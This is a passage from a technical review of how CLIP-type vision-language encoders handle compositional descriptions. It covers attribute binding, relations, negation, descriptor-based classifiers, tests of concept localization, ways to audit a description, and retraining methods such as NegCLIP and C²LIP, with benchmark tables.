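The distances Lo measured in 18 deployed text encoders were 25% to 35% of this ceiling. CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 25%, with a distance of 0.237 and a ceiling of 0.936. NegCLIP, the version retrained on swapped captions, reached the highest share because its captions and their swaps were further apart (0.320) while the ceiling hardly changed. Larger encoders had both larger distances and higher ceilings, so CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 26%, about the same as ViT-B/32.

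These percentages depend on the reference caption, an awkward sentence that an encoder may place far from normal ones. For two objects, the midpoint between the caption and its swap also depends only on the words, not on how they are paired. If the percentages were measured from that midpoint, every encoder would come close to its ceiling. Lo chose the reference without using the pair, but tested only one wording. The distances themselves are better evidence that closeness isn't the obstacle.

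The distance between captions does help predict which tests are hard. Across 14 models, Lo compared it with accuracy on five types of false caption in SugarCrepe. The average distance rose from 0.266 for swapped objects to 0.490 for replaced objects, while accuracy rose from 64.9% to 92.9%, and the correlation over the five averages was 0.99. A caption and its swap share all their words, so they lie close together, which makes it harder to tell which one matches the image. But the distance barely predicts which model is better, with a correlation of only 0.07 across the 14 models. A text encoder can place captions further apart without the image encoder using the difference.

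### Nested descriptions

Some descriptions contain scenes within scenes, such as "a man holding a photo of a red cube and a blue sphere". Lo studied encoders that combine such a description step by step. At each level, the encoder multiplies each part by a vector that marks its role, adds the results and scales the sum to length one. If every combination has b parts and the nesting is D levels deep, the similarity lost by swapping two of the innermost parts is

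$$m(D) = 2b^{-D}$$

With b parts per level, each additional level mixes the changed part with b − 1 unchanged ones, which divides the margin by b. For two parts per level, the margin is 1 at one level, 0.5 at two, 0.25 at three and 0.125 at four. In a vector of 512 numbers, chance overlaps between unrelated parts have a typical size of 0.044. Lo required a margin ten times that size, 0.44, and so could resolve two levels.

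If the encoder uses the same role vectors at every level, it can completely miss some swaps. Multiplying by vectors of +1s and −1s gives the same result in any order, so the encoder can't distinguish the second part of the first part from the first part of the second part.

The formula is exact when all the parts are at right angles. The version for vectors of limited length depends on a step that Lo only outlines, though his simulations agree with it. More importantly, the formula covers only encoders that build their vectors by this recursive rule. CLIP's text transformer reads the whole sentence at once and could treat a familiar nested phrase as a unit. Lo leaves measurements on real nested captions to future work, so the law is a reason to keep descriptions shallow, but it does not establish a depth limit for CLIP.

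### Joint reading or recognition

Both explanations concern how an encoder combines the parts of a caption, but an encoder could also fail on long captions because it doesn't recognize every part. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures to recognize parts from failures to combine them, using 5,000 images from Visual Genome.

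The compositional integration gap is the difference between a model's success rates on a long and a short version of the same test. The long version uses captions built from lists of objects, attributes and relations, such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." This caption has five components, and replacing each one in turn gives five false captions, for instance one with "chair" instead of "sofa". A model passes if it scores the true caption above all the false ones. The short version tests each replacement in a separate pair of captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image", and a model passes if it gets every comparison right.

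Across several kinds of model and 87,000 image–caption pairs, the gap existed but explained only part of the decline as captions got longer. Some decline is inevitable even if an encoder has no difficulty reading the parts of a caption together. An encoder that gets each comparison right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get four in a row right 81% of the time and twelve in a row 54% of the time.

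The gap may also understate how much harder joint reading is, because an encoder that partly guesses has an advantage on the long version. With four components, an encoder that scored captions at random would pass the long version 20% of the time, since it only has to rank the correct caption first out of five. It would pass all four short comparisons only 6% of the time.

In a further analysis of 274,000 pairs, Gandhi and colleagues examined objects, attributes and relations separately. Models got worse at recognizing each type mainly as the number of components of that type increased. For example, adding objects made objects harder to recognize, while adding components of other types mostly helped, perhaps by providing context. The pattern held for ordinary contrastive encoders, encoders retrained for composition and models with other designs.

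This suggests that neither theory can explain every failure. A description with six objects may fail because the encoder misses one of them, however well it handles their arrangement. But the study doesn't directly test whether the encoder reads arrangement, because its false captions replace components and never swap them. A bag-of-words model that recognized every component would pass both versions.

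### What the explanations predict

The two explanations agree about scale. According to the geometric argument, no encoder of any size can succeed with one vector per image and caption. According to the reward argument, more web data of the same kind contains swaps at the same low rate, so it brings little additional pressure to bind. Ma and colleagues found no clear benefit from scale on swapped captions, which fits both and favours neither. The explanations differ more about changes to the training or the scoring:

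| Change | Geometric argument | Reward argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix applied to frozen text vectors | Cannot repair binding | Can help if the vectors already record the pairing | Colour swaps on CLEVR: 58% to 95%; attribute swaps in photographs: 63% to 69% |
| More swapped captions in training | Cannot repair binding | Should help | Swaps on COCO: 62% to 70% |
| Scoring from separate word and patch vectors | Should help | Helps if training rewards the use of arrangement | What's Up: 62.6%, against 25.5% for fine-tuned CLIP |

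The first two rows are evidence against the strict geometric claim, because both kinds of encoder still compare one unit vector with another. But the gains on photographs are modest and may partly come from rejecting odd captions.

The third row fits both explanations. Separate vectors preserve positions that a single vector may blur, but the network that used them also trained on false captions with swapped attributes and relations. The CoRe model scored at chance on the direction of relations, which shows that preserving the information isn't enough.

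NegCLIP is the best-known practical test of the reward explanation, and it does better than CLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps. But it differs from the other retrained encoders Lo measured in three ways: its retraining adjusted all the weights, used COCO captions and included swaps. He proposes training a model with the same captions and swaps but adjusting only a small number of weights, which would show how much of NegCLIP's advantage depends on retraining the whole encoder.

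## What a description in such a classifier tells its reader

If the encoder misses how the things in a description relate to each other, the classifier will mislabel some images. The description will also mislead anyone who reads it to learn how the classifier decides, and readability was the main reason for using a description. How much a description reveals about the classifier's decisions depends on how the classifier uses it and how the search chose it.

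### Lists of descriptors

Most classifiers that rely on CLIP to read descriptions give each class a list of short phrases, called descriptors, instead of one sentence. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each category in a photo. For a hen, these might be its beak and its feathers. The score of class c for image x is the mean

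$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

where D(c) is the list for class c and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between descriptor d and the image. The class with the highest score wins. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 58.46% to 62.97%.

*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) uses the same formula but searches for the descriptors, much as a text-bottleneck classifier searches for its sentence. The search starts from random phrases and uses no class names. A language model takes earlier lists of descriptors, sorted by performance, and writes new ones. The search keeps the new list with the lowest loss on the training images.

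*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, which replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. GPT-3 again writes the phrases and CLIP scores them, but training fits a weight for each phrase-class pair. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 51.7% for a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors. The weights carry information from the training images that the phrases don't contain, so LaBo is not strictly a text-bottleneck classifier.

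Other parts of a system can also let it predict correctly without using the meaning of the words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names in a related classifier with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza". In some examples, one or two of these phrases were still enough for a correct prediction. The cause was the labelling of the training images, which depended on their class and so leaked the answer, rather than CLIP's reading of the phrases.

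Even the plain mean loses information. If u is the image vector and v_d the vector of descriptor d, the mean over n descriptors is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} u\cdot v_d = u\cdot\bar v, \qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} v_d$$

The whole list therefore acts as a single text vector, and a strong match with one descriptor can make up for the absence of another. Menon and Vondrick wanted this, because a photograph rarely shows every feature of its class. But the list can't connect one descriptor with another. In the toy interpreter, the average vector of the list "red, blue, cube, sphere" points in exactly the same direction as the vectors for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". Any binding of an attribute to an object has to happen inside a single descriptor, and CLIP is weak at this kind of binding.

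### Random words in place of descriptors

Menon and Vondrick include the class name in every descriptor, as in "hen, which has a beak", because a descriptor's meaning can depend on the class. A long tail on a mouse is still shorter than a short tail on an elephant. They present the descriptor scores as the reasons for a decision, but a high score for "hen, which has a beak" may come from the word "hen" rather than the beak.

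Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested how much the descriptors contribute. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name but replaces the descriptor with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". They also tried several ways of spoiling GPT-3's descriptors. The table gives averages over eight datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| What follows the class name | Accuracy (%) |
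|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| One random selection of GPT-3's descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| The class's own descriptors, with their words shuffled | 57.55 |
| The descriptors of another class | 55.03 |

Random text helped as much as GPT-3's descriptors. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over many versions of the prompt. The formula above suggests how this could work. Every descriptor vector has a part due to the class name and a part due to the rest of the text. Averaging largely cancels the random parts, and what remains of them is similar for every class.

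Descriptors improved ImageNet accuracy by 4.5 points over Menon and Vondrick's baseline, which was the bare class name. When Roth and colleagues started all prompts with the usual "A photo of a", the gain was only 1.1 points.

The last two rows of the table show that the descriptors affect CLIP's results. Using another class's list lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average. Shuffling the words of the right list lowered it by about 1 point, so their arrangement matters less. Among 200 species of birds, accuracy was 52.5% with either the right list or the wrong one, so reading that a species has a red crown and a white belly would tell someone little about how the classifier recognizes it.

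A later reply, *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), finds that the meaning of descriptions helps if the descriptions are well selected. It selects them using feedback from the encoder's vectors and reports that they distinguish classes even without averaging over prompts that contain the class name. Menon and Vondrick give a small example of this. They added a few pictures of the game Wordle and the ship Ever Given, which both became widely known after CLIP was trained. Descriptors retrieved all of the pictures, while the names alone retrieved one picture of the ship and none of Wordle.

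Chiquier and colleagues also tested names and descriptors separately, on five families of plants, animals and fungi with five or six species each. Guessing would score about 19% on average. GPT-3's descriptors without the species names averaged 21.7%, the names alone 27.9%, and both together 29.6%. The descriptors found by the search, also without names, averaged 50.1%. Descriptors alone can therefore carry a good deal of information about a class if the search selects them by how CLIP responds. These results don't show whether CLIP responds to them for the reasons a person would.

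### Descriptions that encoders prefer

In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) examined which descriptions encoders match most closely to images of a class. They used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B to write descriptions of each class. The reward was the average cosine similarity between the description and images of the class, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing. The resulting descriptions classified images better than a standard set of 80 generic templates in 33 of the 42 combinations of seven encoders and six datasets.

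ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by content. Many were uninformative, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. In 26 of the 33 cases, such descriptions produced almost all or a considerable part of the improvement. Informative descriptions clearly helped in 19 cases, but in 15 of those, a large share of the benefit came from non-visual information, such as the fact that a bird is North American.

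| CLIP's accuracy with | Flowers (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic templates | 63.3 | 51.5 |
| Uninformative descriptions | 72.2 | 46.5 |
| Descriptions with visual information | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Descriptions with only non-visual information | 73.5 | 50.4 |

CLIP classified flowers better with uninformative text than with descriptions of their appearance, but it classified birds best with visual descriptions. The flower comparison may be uneven because, judging by the percentages, only about 5 of the 25 descriptions per flower were visual, while about 9 were non-visual and 11 were uninformative. WaffleCLIP shows that averaging over more texts can help by itself.

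The reward also measures only how close a text is to images of its own class. A phrase typical of web captions can raise that score for any photograph, so a high reward doesn't show that the phrase distinguishes one class from another. The accuracy figures are better evidence, although the class name again contributes to them.

The descriptions that work best also differ between encoders. CLIP scored 73.7% on flowers with descriptions trained on its own responses and 69.8% with those trained for ALIGN, another contrastive encoder. Optimizing texts about Chihuahuas for SigLIP produced stories about someone's dead pet. A search that maximizes an encoder's score therefore finds text that suits that encoder but may not describe the concept well. The search in a text-bottleneck classifier also favors such text unless the builder restricts the candidates to plausible visual descriptions.

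### Whether a high score means that the thing is there

All these classifiers use many words at once. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the simpler question of whether CLIP's score for a single concept shows that the concept is present. For each test they chose a concept, a class strongly linked to it, and a second class that never has it. For the concept "tail", they compared CLIP's average score across three sets of pictures: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas.

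They did this for 10 combinations from ImageNet, 9 from MonumAI (photographs of monuments, with concepts such as "pointed arch") and 10 from CUB, the bird dataset. For each combination, they drew ten random samples of images. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept scored higher than those with it.

| Dataset | Linked class, concept present | Linked class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
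|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

Random guessing would have a failure rate of 0.50. On ImageNet, removing the concept lowered the average score by 0.17, while changing the class lowered it by 4.53. The score for "tail" therefore mostly reflects whether the picture shows the kind of thing that has a tail. CLIP can still rank photographs well for descriptions like "a dog" because those photographs come from very different scenes and a dog is a whole object.

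The study has weaknesses that could exaggerate the problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the pictures without the concept are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher. In CUB, an automatic detector decided which pictures show the concept, and if it was often wrong, even a perfect interpreter would have a failure rate near 0.50. The study also covers few combinations, and some of its concepts are obscure, such as "serliana", a kind of arched opening. But the same pattern appears on ImageNet with ordinary words such as "wheel", "handle" and "wing".

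Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, offer a more favourable view. Their method, EZPC, multiplies CLIP's image vector and the vector of each class name by the same matrix A. Each column of A starts as the text vector of one concept, such as "has feathers". The two results then list how strongly the image and the class name activate each concept, and the class score is the sum over concepts of the two activations multiplied together:

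$$s(x,k)=\sum_{j}(uA)_j\,(t_kA)_j$$

Here u is the image vector and t_k is the vector of class name k. Each term is the amount one concept adds to the score. Training keeps A close to the original concept vectors while making the scores reproduce CLIP's predictions.

EZPC's accuracy is within about a point of CLIP's on four of five datasets and five points lower on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The concepts also look meaningful. The pictures that most strongly activate "large wings" are of birds, and those for "a red background" have prominent red tones. In pictures of the indigo bunting, the activation for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

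These results show that CLIP's response to many simple phrases is related to their meaning. They don't conflict with the failure rates above, because a phrase can retrieve suitable pictures from a varied collection even if CLIP's response to it doesn't show whether a feature is visible in a particular picture. In EZPC's explanations, for example, a picture of the sea activated "a hammock", which it didn't contain, and the cardinal, a red bird, activated "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The location test covered only one species, and its second concept was something that species never has.

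Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the terms add up to the score. The sum is exact, but the term labelled "hammock" may not detect hammocks. When they gave more weight to reproducing CLIP's predictions, accuracy rose slightly and unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the labels are right.

### The argument from search

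If single concepts are already uncertain, how a sentence combines them is even less informative. The argument below relies on the properties of the search and the interpreter, and no experiment has established its conclusion.

Suppose a search for the description with the lowest loss selects "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere". If the interpreter barely distinguishes this sentence from the one with the colours swapped, the two get nearly equal scores on every picture, and so nearly equal losses. The examples then provide almost no basis for choosing between them, and the classifier would make nearly the same predictions with either. The arrangement in the selected sentence must therefore come from the proposal model, which writes the candidates, or from accidental differences in the scores.

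The size of the effect is easy to bound. Suppose that the classifier turns each score into a yes-or-no probability, as SigLIP does, that the two sentences' scores differ by at most ε on each of n examples, and that the scale is t. Then

$$|L(w)-L(w')|\le n\,t\,\varepsilon$$

because this loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of the scaled score. With four examples, a scale of 100 and ε = 0.001, the losses differ by at most 0.4. The examples can then favour one arrangement by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.5. Small changes of wording, such as adding a full stop, also change CLIP's scores, so even the direction of such a preference may be accidental.

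The proposal model can have a much stronger influence. If it writes w′ only 1% of the time, w′ has less than a 10% chance of being among ten candidates, so the search usually doesn't evaluate it. Chiquier and colleagues consider this influence an advantage of using a language model because it keeps the candidates grammatical and sensible. The grammar of the resulting description is therefore evidence about the language model that wrote it.

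A good proposal model may well describe the arrangement in the example pictures correctly, for instance by writing that the red cube is on the left. But even if that sentence accurately describes the concept, the classifier may not use the cube's position.

The argument assumes that the encoder ignores how the particular sentence arranges the cube and the sphere, and it fails if the encoder does read the arrangement in the kind of pictures at hand. An encoder may also give the two arrangements clearly different scores for a reason unrelated to the picture, such as giving more weight to early words. The search would then consistently prefer one arrangement, but the reader still could not learn from that preference how the cube and the sphere are arranged.

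The choice of examples also affects whether the builder can detect the problem. With only positive examples, both sentences can fit well. Suppose the builder adds an equal number of pictures with the colours exchanged and labels them as negative. If the interpreter gives both kinds of picture the same score, neither sentence can separate them, and the loss can't fall below that of guessing. The search still can't find the right rule, but the builder can now see the problem from the high loss.

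A direct test would run the same search twice, with proposal models that tend to produce opposite arrangements. If the argument is right, the winning sentence should change with the proposal model, while the predictions stay almost the same. The closest existing evidence is an experiment by Roth and colleagues in which shuffled descriptors performed nearly as well as intact ones. It supports the premise that order has little effect, but the class name accounted for much of the performance, and the descriptors were not chosen by a search.

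### Two objections to the argument

The collection may contain no pictures of the rearranged scene, such as a horse riding a man. The sentence "a man riding a horse" and the list "man, riding, horse" then pick out the same pictures, and it seems pedantic to say that the sentence misdescribes the classifier.

This objection holds for readers who only want to know which pictures in the collection the classifier will accept. But people also read descriptions to predict how the classifier will treat new kinds of pictures, such as cartoons, and the two rules can give different answers for those. They can also give different answers for ordinary photographs. If a third of the pictures that show a dog and a tree have the dog in front, a classifier for "a dog behind a tree" that accepts every picture with both will wrongly accept that third.

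Another objection draws on a familiar view in the philosophy of language, that words mean what the community of speakers uses them to mean. On this view, "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" means the same thing whatever CLIP does with it, and an interpreter that ignores the arrangement misapplies the description without changing its meaning.

The ordinary meaning of a classifier's description provides a standard for judging the classifier's predictions, but it doesn't show what rule the classifier follows. Suppose a sign at a restaurant says "no dogs except guide dogs", and the doorman turns every dog away. The doorman is making a mistake because the sign still means what it says, but someone who wants to know which dogs get in has to watch what he does.

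The objection does separate two uses of a description. It can specify what the classifier should accept, so that people can check predictions against it, or report what the classifier does accept, which is what people usually want from an interpretable classifier. Only the second use requires the interpreter to read the description as people do. Editing a description also requires this, because an edit works as intended only if CLIP responds to the changed words. When Menon and Vondrick replaced "a groom wearing a tuxedo" in the descriptors for weddings with other traditional clothing, recognition of weddings from other cultures improved. A similar edit that only changed who wears what might have no effect.

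### Which forms of description to trust

The table applies to CLIP-type encoders that compare one image vector with one text vector. The last column rates the evidence for each statement in the third column, based on the studies above and the tests of attributes, relations, length and negation.

| Form | Example | What the encoder registers | Picture that exposes the error | Strength of evidence |
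|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | "a dog"; "a tail" | Whole objects fairly well; for parts, mostly the kind of thing they belong to | A cat whose tail is hidden | Strong for whole objects, moderate for parts |
| One object with an attribute | "a red cube" | Both words, but hardly their connection once there is a second object | A blue cube beside a red sphere | Strong |
| List of objects | "a cup, a plate and a fork" | The objects, with less weight for each as the list grows | The same table without the fork | Moderate |
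| Two objects with attributes | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | The colours and shapes, with little information about the pairing | The same objects with their colours exchanged | Strong |
| Directed relation | "a dog behind a tree" | The objects and some actions, but rarely the direction | The same dog in front of the tree | Strong |
| Count | "three cups" | The kind of object, but hardly the number | The same scene with two cups | Limited, mainly 100 edited pictures |
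| Negation | "a beach with no people" | Mostly the excluded thing, as if the sentence affirmed it | The same beach with people | Strong for objects, weaker for attributes and contrasts |
| Nested phrase | "a man holding a photo of a red cube" | Probably the things it names | A man beside a real red cube, holding a different photo | Weak, mainly theory and simulation |

The safest descriptions name one whole object, or an object and its attribute when the pictures contain little else. A list is safe if its objects are easy to see and the other pictures lack several of them. For other kinds of description, the reader can assume that the encoder registers the named things, but not that it registers the rest of the sentence.

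The ratings describe averages over many scenes, so a description in a risky row may still work well on a particular collection, and "a tail" may fail on a collection of cats. Only testing the description itself can show whether it works.

### Auditing a description

An audit changes the description in a known way and compares the scores on pictures that differ only in that respect. For "a dog behind a tree", it could use these three tests:

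| Change | New description | Pictures | A correct interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | "a tree behind a dog" | The dog behind the tree, and the same dog in front of it | scores each picture higher with its own description |
| Negate | "a tree with no dog" | The tree with the dog, and the tree alone | scores the tree alone higher |
| Paraphrase | "a tree in front of a dog" | The same two pictures as for the swap | ranks them as the original does, with similar scores |

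The important comparison is between pictures for a fixed description, as in Winoground's image score. The pictures should come from the same scene. A builder can take both using a tripod or edit one to make the other, but should check every edited picture by eye, as in CompoSET.

Each test also needs a control that shows whether the encoder detects the parts at all. Suppose the original description scores 0.280 with the dog behind the tree, 0.279 with the dog in front, and 0.240 with the dog removed. Removing the dog lowers the score by 0.040, so the encoder detects it, but moving the dog lowers the score by only 0.001. If removing the dog had also lowered the score by only 0.001, the problem would be detecting the dog, and the swap test would be weak evidence about arrangement.

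One pair of pictures isn't enough to show that an encoder registers the arrangement, because an encoder that ignores it will rank about half of such pairs correctly by chance. With 20 pairs from separate scenes, random ranking gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the classifier uses a threshold, the pictures that fit the description should also score above it and the others below it, across all the scenes.

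For descriptors that include a class name, the audit should also replace the descriptive words with random ones, as WaffleCLIP does. If the predictions hardly change, the descriptors don't explain them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing relevant concepts with terms from Roman law and random strings.

An easier check needs no special pictures. The builder ranks the images the classifier will receive by how well they match the original description, then ranks them again using the swapped one. If the two rankings are almost the same, the arrangement makes no practical difference to how the classifier sorts that collection. The collection may contain no rearranged scenes, so the builder still needs the matched pairs to test whether the classifier makes mistakes.

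If the description fails the swap test, the builder can try "a dog and a tree". If this sorts the collection in nearly the same way as the original, it is the better description to show readers, because it describes only what the classifier could detect.

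## Retrained encoders and other interpreters

Someone who wants a description to mean what it says can retrain the encoder, change how it compares image and text, or replace it with another kind of interpreter. "A red cube to the left of a blue sphere, and no cone" is a good test of all three, because it needs binding, a direction and a negation. The toy interpreter, with "cone" as one more vector at right angles to the rest, scores four pictures like this:

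| Picture | Fits the description? | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube on the left, blue sphere on the right | yes | 0.89 |
| The same with the colours exchanged | no | 0.89 |
| The first picture mirrored | no | 0.89 |
| The first picture with a green cone added | no | 0.91 |

A better interpreter has to score the first picture above the other three.

### Retraining with false captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by retraining CLIP with rearranged captions. For each caption in COCO, a parser finds two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases and swaps them. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Each batch also includes images that closely resemble others in the batch, so that the encoder has to tell similar scenes apart.

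The false captions enter the loss as extra wrong answers. If v_j⁻ is the vector of the false version of caption j, the loss for choosing a caption for image i is

$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j^{-}}}$$

When training includes swapped captions, an encoder that can't tell a caption from its swapped version gives the true caption a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69 per image. In ordinary training, the same failure adds almost nothing to the loss. However, the swapped captions have no matching images, so training never requires the encoder to find the image that a swapped caption describes.

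Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained their model for five epochs on a single graphics card. They also trained a control model on the same COCO captions, but without the added false captions.

| | CLIP (%) | Control (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome Relation | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Visual Genome Attribution | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| COCO order | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Flickr30k order | 59 | 50 | 91 |
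| ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| COCO, right photograph ranked first | 30 | 42 | 41 |

The control shows that the false captions produced the gains in word order, since ordinary retraining made those scores worse. But a text-only model can pass ARO's order tests, so 86% and 91% are weak evidence of better matching. The results for single relations are more informative:

| Relation | Cases | CLIP (%) | Control (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
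|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The average of 81% gives every relation equal weight, even though "left" and "right" make up 65% of the cases and did not improve. Accuracy on "wearing" improved enormously, but a reader can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without seeing the picture.

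NegCLIP's results on "in front of" and "behind" suggest that it learned to prefer captions that name the nearer object first, rather than learning the prepositions. If the pictures for the two prepositions are similar, an encoder that ignores the preposition and has this preference will be right about "in front of" as often as it is wrong about "behind", so its two accuracies will add up to 100%. NegCLIP's add up to 104%. The preference may come from the COCO captions, which probably tend to name the foreground object first. The control, which was trained on the same captions, shifted in the same direction.

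NegCLIP also loses more accuracy on ordinary recognition than the first table suggests. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the models classify ImageNet images by matching them with class names, NegCLIP is 55.7% accurate and CLIP is 63.3% accurate. The 75% and 72% above probably come from classifiers trained on the image vectors, which would explain why they are so much higher. The 7.6-point drop is the relevant one for an interpreter, because an interpreter depends on matching images with text.

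### Whether true rewordings survive

If all the altered captions in an encoder's training data are false, the encoder can lower its loss by detecting the alteration. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this with altered captions that are still true. For 28,748 images, they reordered the caption but kept each attribute with its object, so "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat". For another 27,443, they replaced a word with a near-synonym. For example, "cutting board next to pan" became "cutting board near pan", while the false version was "cutting board far from pan".

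A model passes an item if both true captions score higher than the false one, which random scores would achieve a third of the time. Kamath and colleagues call an item brittle if the false caption scores between the two true ones. From their figures one can also work out how often the reworded caption beats the false caption, whatever happens to the original:

| | Original beats false (%) | Reworded beats false (%) | Both (%) |
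|---|---|---|---|
| **Word replaced** | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Trained on true and false alterations | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 |
| **Caption reordered** | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 70.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| Trained on true and false alterations | 73.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |

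DAC-LLM is another retrained CLIP. Its training used false captions with a replaced word, along with several captions that a language model wrote for each image. It scores 87.6% at rejecting captions with a replaced word, but does no better than guessing when the true caption also has a replaced word. It appears to have learned to penalize replaced words whether or not they change the meaning.

The same charge fits NegCLIP poorly. Its brittleness on reordered captions rose from 21.7% to 26.4%, which Kamath and colleagues count as oversensitivity. But the share of items on which both true captions score below the false one fell from 28.7% to 16.9%, so part of the rise comes from items that went from two errors to one. NegCLIP recognizes a true reordering more often than CLIP does, though some of that improvement may again come from the wording, because the false captions in this test are often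 implausible.

Retraining can also change the scale of the scores. In the word-replacement test, CLIP gave the original caption an average cosine of 0.234, the false one 0.226 and the true rewording 0.229. DAC-LLM's averages were 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131. A threshold of 0.20, reasonable for CLIP, would reject the average true caption under DAC-LLM. A classifier that uses a threshold therefore needs a new one when its encoder is replaced.

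As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues had a language model write a true rewording of each of 591,753 COCO captions, then trained an encoder on the original, the false version and the rewording together. This encoder had the highest joint score on replaced words in the table, and its average cosines (0.232, 0.220 and 0.231) stayed on CLIP's scale. But training on one kind of rewording didn't carry over to the other. When only reordered captions were used in training, the joint score on replaced words was 51.6% instead of 58.0%. A builder who wants scores to stay stable under every paraphrase would apparently need training examples of every kind of paraphrase.

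### Training on phrases instead

Pham and colleagues use no false captions. They argue that an encoder can match a long caption to the right image from its individual words alone, but often can't do this with a short phrase. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so to match "a red couch" correctly, an encoder has to register that the couch is red. A batch is far more likely to contain a grey couch beside a red lamp than a full caption with its words swapped, so ordinary data can supply some of the training signal for binding attributes to objects that long captions don't provide.

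Their method, C²LIP, starts from SigLIP and adds two terms to its loss. A parser extracts the noun phrases from each caption, and each phrase gets a vector from the text encoder's outputs for its words. One term trains the image vector to match every phrase from its own caption and no phrase from other captions. The other uses each phrase to pick out the relevant patches of the image, averages them, and compares the result with the phrase. This is meant to make the encoder link each colour to its object before it compresses the patches into one vector. Pham and colleagues believe this compression causes "a complete loss" of such associations, which is too strong, since linear probes can recover them from CLIP's final vectors. Still, the associations may be easier to preserve in a form that matches the text if the patches represent them clearly.

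C²LIP uses its extra components only during training. When run, it compares one image vector with one text vector and takes exactly as much compute as SigLIP. The table shows scores for choosing the true caption on swaps. In SugarCrepe++, two true captions must both score higher than the false one.

| Encoder | SugarCrepe swaps (%) | SugarCrepe++ swaps (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 0.1 |
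| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.8 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP retrained on the same data, ordinary loss | 69.7 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | 73.1 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

C²LIP loses 2.6 points on ImageNet, while NegCLIP loses 7.6 relative to its own starting point. C²LIP also improves retrieval on Flickr30k and COCO. About half of its gain on SugarCrepe's swaps came from retraining on detailed captions alone, as the row for the ordinary loss shows, but most of its gain on SugarCrepe++ came from the new terms.

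C²LIP improves mostly on attributes. Compared with SigLIP retrained on the same data, it gained 4.6 points on exchanged attributes in SugarCrepe and 2.0 points on exchanged objects, where it still scored only 67.3%. Training on noun phrases should help more with attributes, because "a red cube" is a noun phrase, which leaves out the cube's relation to the sphere. In the example, C²LIP might help with the colours, but nothing in its training targets "left" or "no cone". Even on exchanged attributes in SugarCrepe++, the easiest of these cases for C²LIP, it failed on a third of the items.

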